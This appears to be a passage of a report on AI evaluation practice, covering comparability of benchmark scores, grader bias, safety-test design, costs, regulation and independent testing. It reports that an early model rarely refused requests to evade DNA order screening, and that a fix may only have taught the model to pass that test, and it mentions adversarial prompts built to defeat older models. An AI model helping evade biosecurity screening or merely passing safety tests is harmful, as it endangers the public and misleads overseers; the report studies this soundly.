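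In eight of the 23 tests, a Claude model graded some or all of the answers. Anthropic used four different Claude models as graders and describes only one as the publisher's default. A change of grader is sometimes unavoidable. The research test DRACO originally used Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer available. DRACO reports that a different grader could move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. A developer that grades its own model with another of its models should publish a check against human graders or another company's model, since readers have good reason to suspect bias.

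Anthropic's standard errors are also hard to compare between tests. Anthropic reports errors of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, and explains that models solve most of the science tasks either almost always or almost never. But the Terminal-Bench 4.0 errors match what the simple formula gives for 660 to 990 independent attempts, even though there were only 66 tasks. An error that accounted for the choice of tasks would probably be much larger.

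OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on several of the same public tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, AutomationBench and OSWorld 2.0. The two companies' numbers aren't necessarily comparable, even on the same test. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra from a simulation that also measured speed. Anthropic reports 77.9% for Fable 5.1 with partial credit and 41.7% without, on a corrected set of tasks released in August. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't directly comparable with results on earlier releases of the test.

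Safety tests are much less standardized. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only OpenAI's own tests in its chapters on harmful requests and robustness, except for one test run with the security company Gray Swan. Many of the prompts come from difficult conversations with users, so publishing them could expose private information. OpenAI says scores from its earlier cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones.

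Some of these tests also favor new models. OpenAI built one set from cases that its existing models handled badly, and used attacking programs to write other prompts designed to defeat past models. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If testers keep only the requests that the old model mishandled, the new model will mishandle about 10% of those and look far safer, though it is no safer overall. OpenAI warns that older models should be expected to score low on the adversarial prompts. Half of those prompts come from an attacking program that OpenAI did not use for training. This shows whether the new model also resists unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage for older models.

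Anthropic relies on outside specialists' tests to assess its models' dangerous biology capabilities, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. After Anthropic recently updated its software for this test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. All four scores are far above the experts' average of 0.221, which Anthropic uses as its threshold for notable ability.

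Readers also need to know which results a company used to make its decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) helps by separating the tests the company used to assess each danger level from "additional informational assessments".

### What smaller companies can manage

Most companies that use language models didn't train them and can't afford a testing department. AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), a draft from Singapore, proposed a minimum set of tests for any model before release, covering bias, factual accuracy, toxic language, robustness and data governance. A hospital that uses a model to summarize medical reports needs to know more, such as whether the summaries leave out a diagnosis.

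In 2025 the foundation and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test applications already in use. It paired 17 organizations, in fields including healthcare and finance, with 16 specialist testing firms. The organizations rarely had suitable test data, so people and AI models had to write realistic and unusual cases. The participants learned to check an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, which often doesn't show where an error began. They found language models useful as graders, as long as people checked their judgments.

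The pilot suggests that a company without its own testers can assess a product with expert help. It provides little evidence about reproducibility, because each test was designed for one application and the pilot didn't compare two firms' results on the same application.

### Obstacles and remedies

Cost is a serious obstacle for tests of agents. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that running its collection of benchmarks on Claude Fable 5.2 at the highest setting took 275 million output tokens. At the list price of $40 per million, the output cost $11,000. The 28.3 billion input tokens would have cost another $226,000 at full price, though the discount for repeated input can reach 98%. Developers don't pay list prices for their own models, but they test many versions.

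Testers can reduce the cost by using a sample of the items. Anthropic runs 1,000 of BenchCAD's 17,900 items and has found that the result is usually within 0.01 of the full score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Private scaffolds make results hard to repeat. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, Anthropic measured 67.1% for Mythos 5. The test's publisher, Databricks, measured 57.9% for Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, while Databricks supplied them as images. A developer can report one score from its customers' set-up and one from a standard set-up, as with fixed and elicited scores.

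Some test items are too dangerous to publish. A specialist organization can keep them private and test each company's models, as SecureBio does for biology. A sealed testbed such as NIST's AITE could do the same for other subjects. The developer then depends on the tester's schedule.

Staff are short of time before a launch, and mistakes get through. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and corrected the model's HealthBench scores on September 22 because of a misconfiguration. OpenAI created HealthBench, so even a company that created a public test can set it up incorrectly. Testing a reference model first takes little time and would catch many such mistakes.

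Exercises with human experts take much longer. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists worked with language-model specialists for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the exercise for Mythos 5.2 had 16 participants in each of two scenarios. He complains that readers can't tell what result would have led Anthropic to place the model in a higher danger category. A public suite can't replace these exercises, but companies can publish the instructions, the scoring rubric and the threshold in advance. Anthropic may skip the most laborious studies for models that aren't more capable than earlier ones.

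Developers may also train a model towards a test, deliberately or not. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case where the motive was good. With the outer safety filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The model may have become safer in general or only on requests like SecureBio's, and repeating the same test can't show which.

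A second set of hidden items can help show whether a model benefits from having seen the public ones. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 met every requirement in 19.1% of cases on the public tasks of the Legal Agent Benchmark, while Artificial Analysis measured 16.7% on 120 hidden tasks. The share of individual requirements met was slightly higher on the hidden tasks, at 93.3% against 90.8%. These results show no sign of a large advantage from having seen the public tasks, but 120 tasks are too few to rule out a modest one, and the two testers used different software and effort settings.

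### What the law requires

Anthropic has a single compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter asks for rigorous evaluations that have internal validity (the result isn't due to a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to conditions outside the test), and reproducibility (someone can repeat the result).

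California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

None of these rules requires a common test suite, so two companies could both comply using in-house tests whose scores can't be compared. Common tests would make compliance easier to check, since an auditor could start from published reference results. The Illinois audits could provide new evidence about in-house testing if the auditors rerun some of the tests instead of only checking that a company followed its own procedures.

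### Who should run the tests for a release

One proposal is that independent bodies run every benchmark a company reports at a launch. The company would choose the tests and submit a nearly final model at least a week before release. The independent bodies would run each test with a standard set-up, and also with the company's own set-up if asked, then publish the results on launch day. Companies, governments and donors would share the funding so that the work didn't depend on any single funder. The proposal is modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily, and when Euro NCAP changes its tests, it marks the old and new ratings as not comparable.

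The strongest reason for the change is that companies' methods differ and keep changing. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and later models on all 500, while OpenAI used a subset of 477 from o3-mini onwards. A model that solves 80% of the 477 could score anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on the full set, depending on its results on the other 23 tasks. That difference is enough to reorder the leading models, even if both companies report their results honestly. An independent body would also have no reason to prefer its own model as the grader.

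The schedule is realistic for many tests. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Long agent tests need more machines. In FrontierSWE, a set of 34 engineering tasks with five trials each, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours per task. At that rate, all the trials for one model take about 3,400 hours, or about a week with 20 running in parallel.

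But a week before launch is late to discover a dangerous ability, because companies use new models internally before they release them. OpenAI now requires models like GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before staff can use them. Anthropic tests several versions during training, so its staff can look in the training data for the cause when results change between versions. An outsider who receives one nearly final version can't do this.

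If companies relied on a single independent body for testing, there would also be no second result to compare with its own. Companies should therefore keep testing in-house throughout development, and independent bodies should repeat the tests behind the main claims at launch. Until such bodies exist, companies could agree on a common protocol for the public tests they already have in common and use it to retest their older models. This would at least make the next set of launch announcements comparable.
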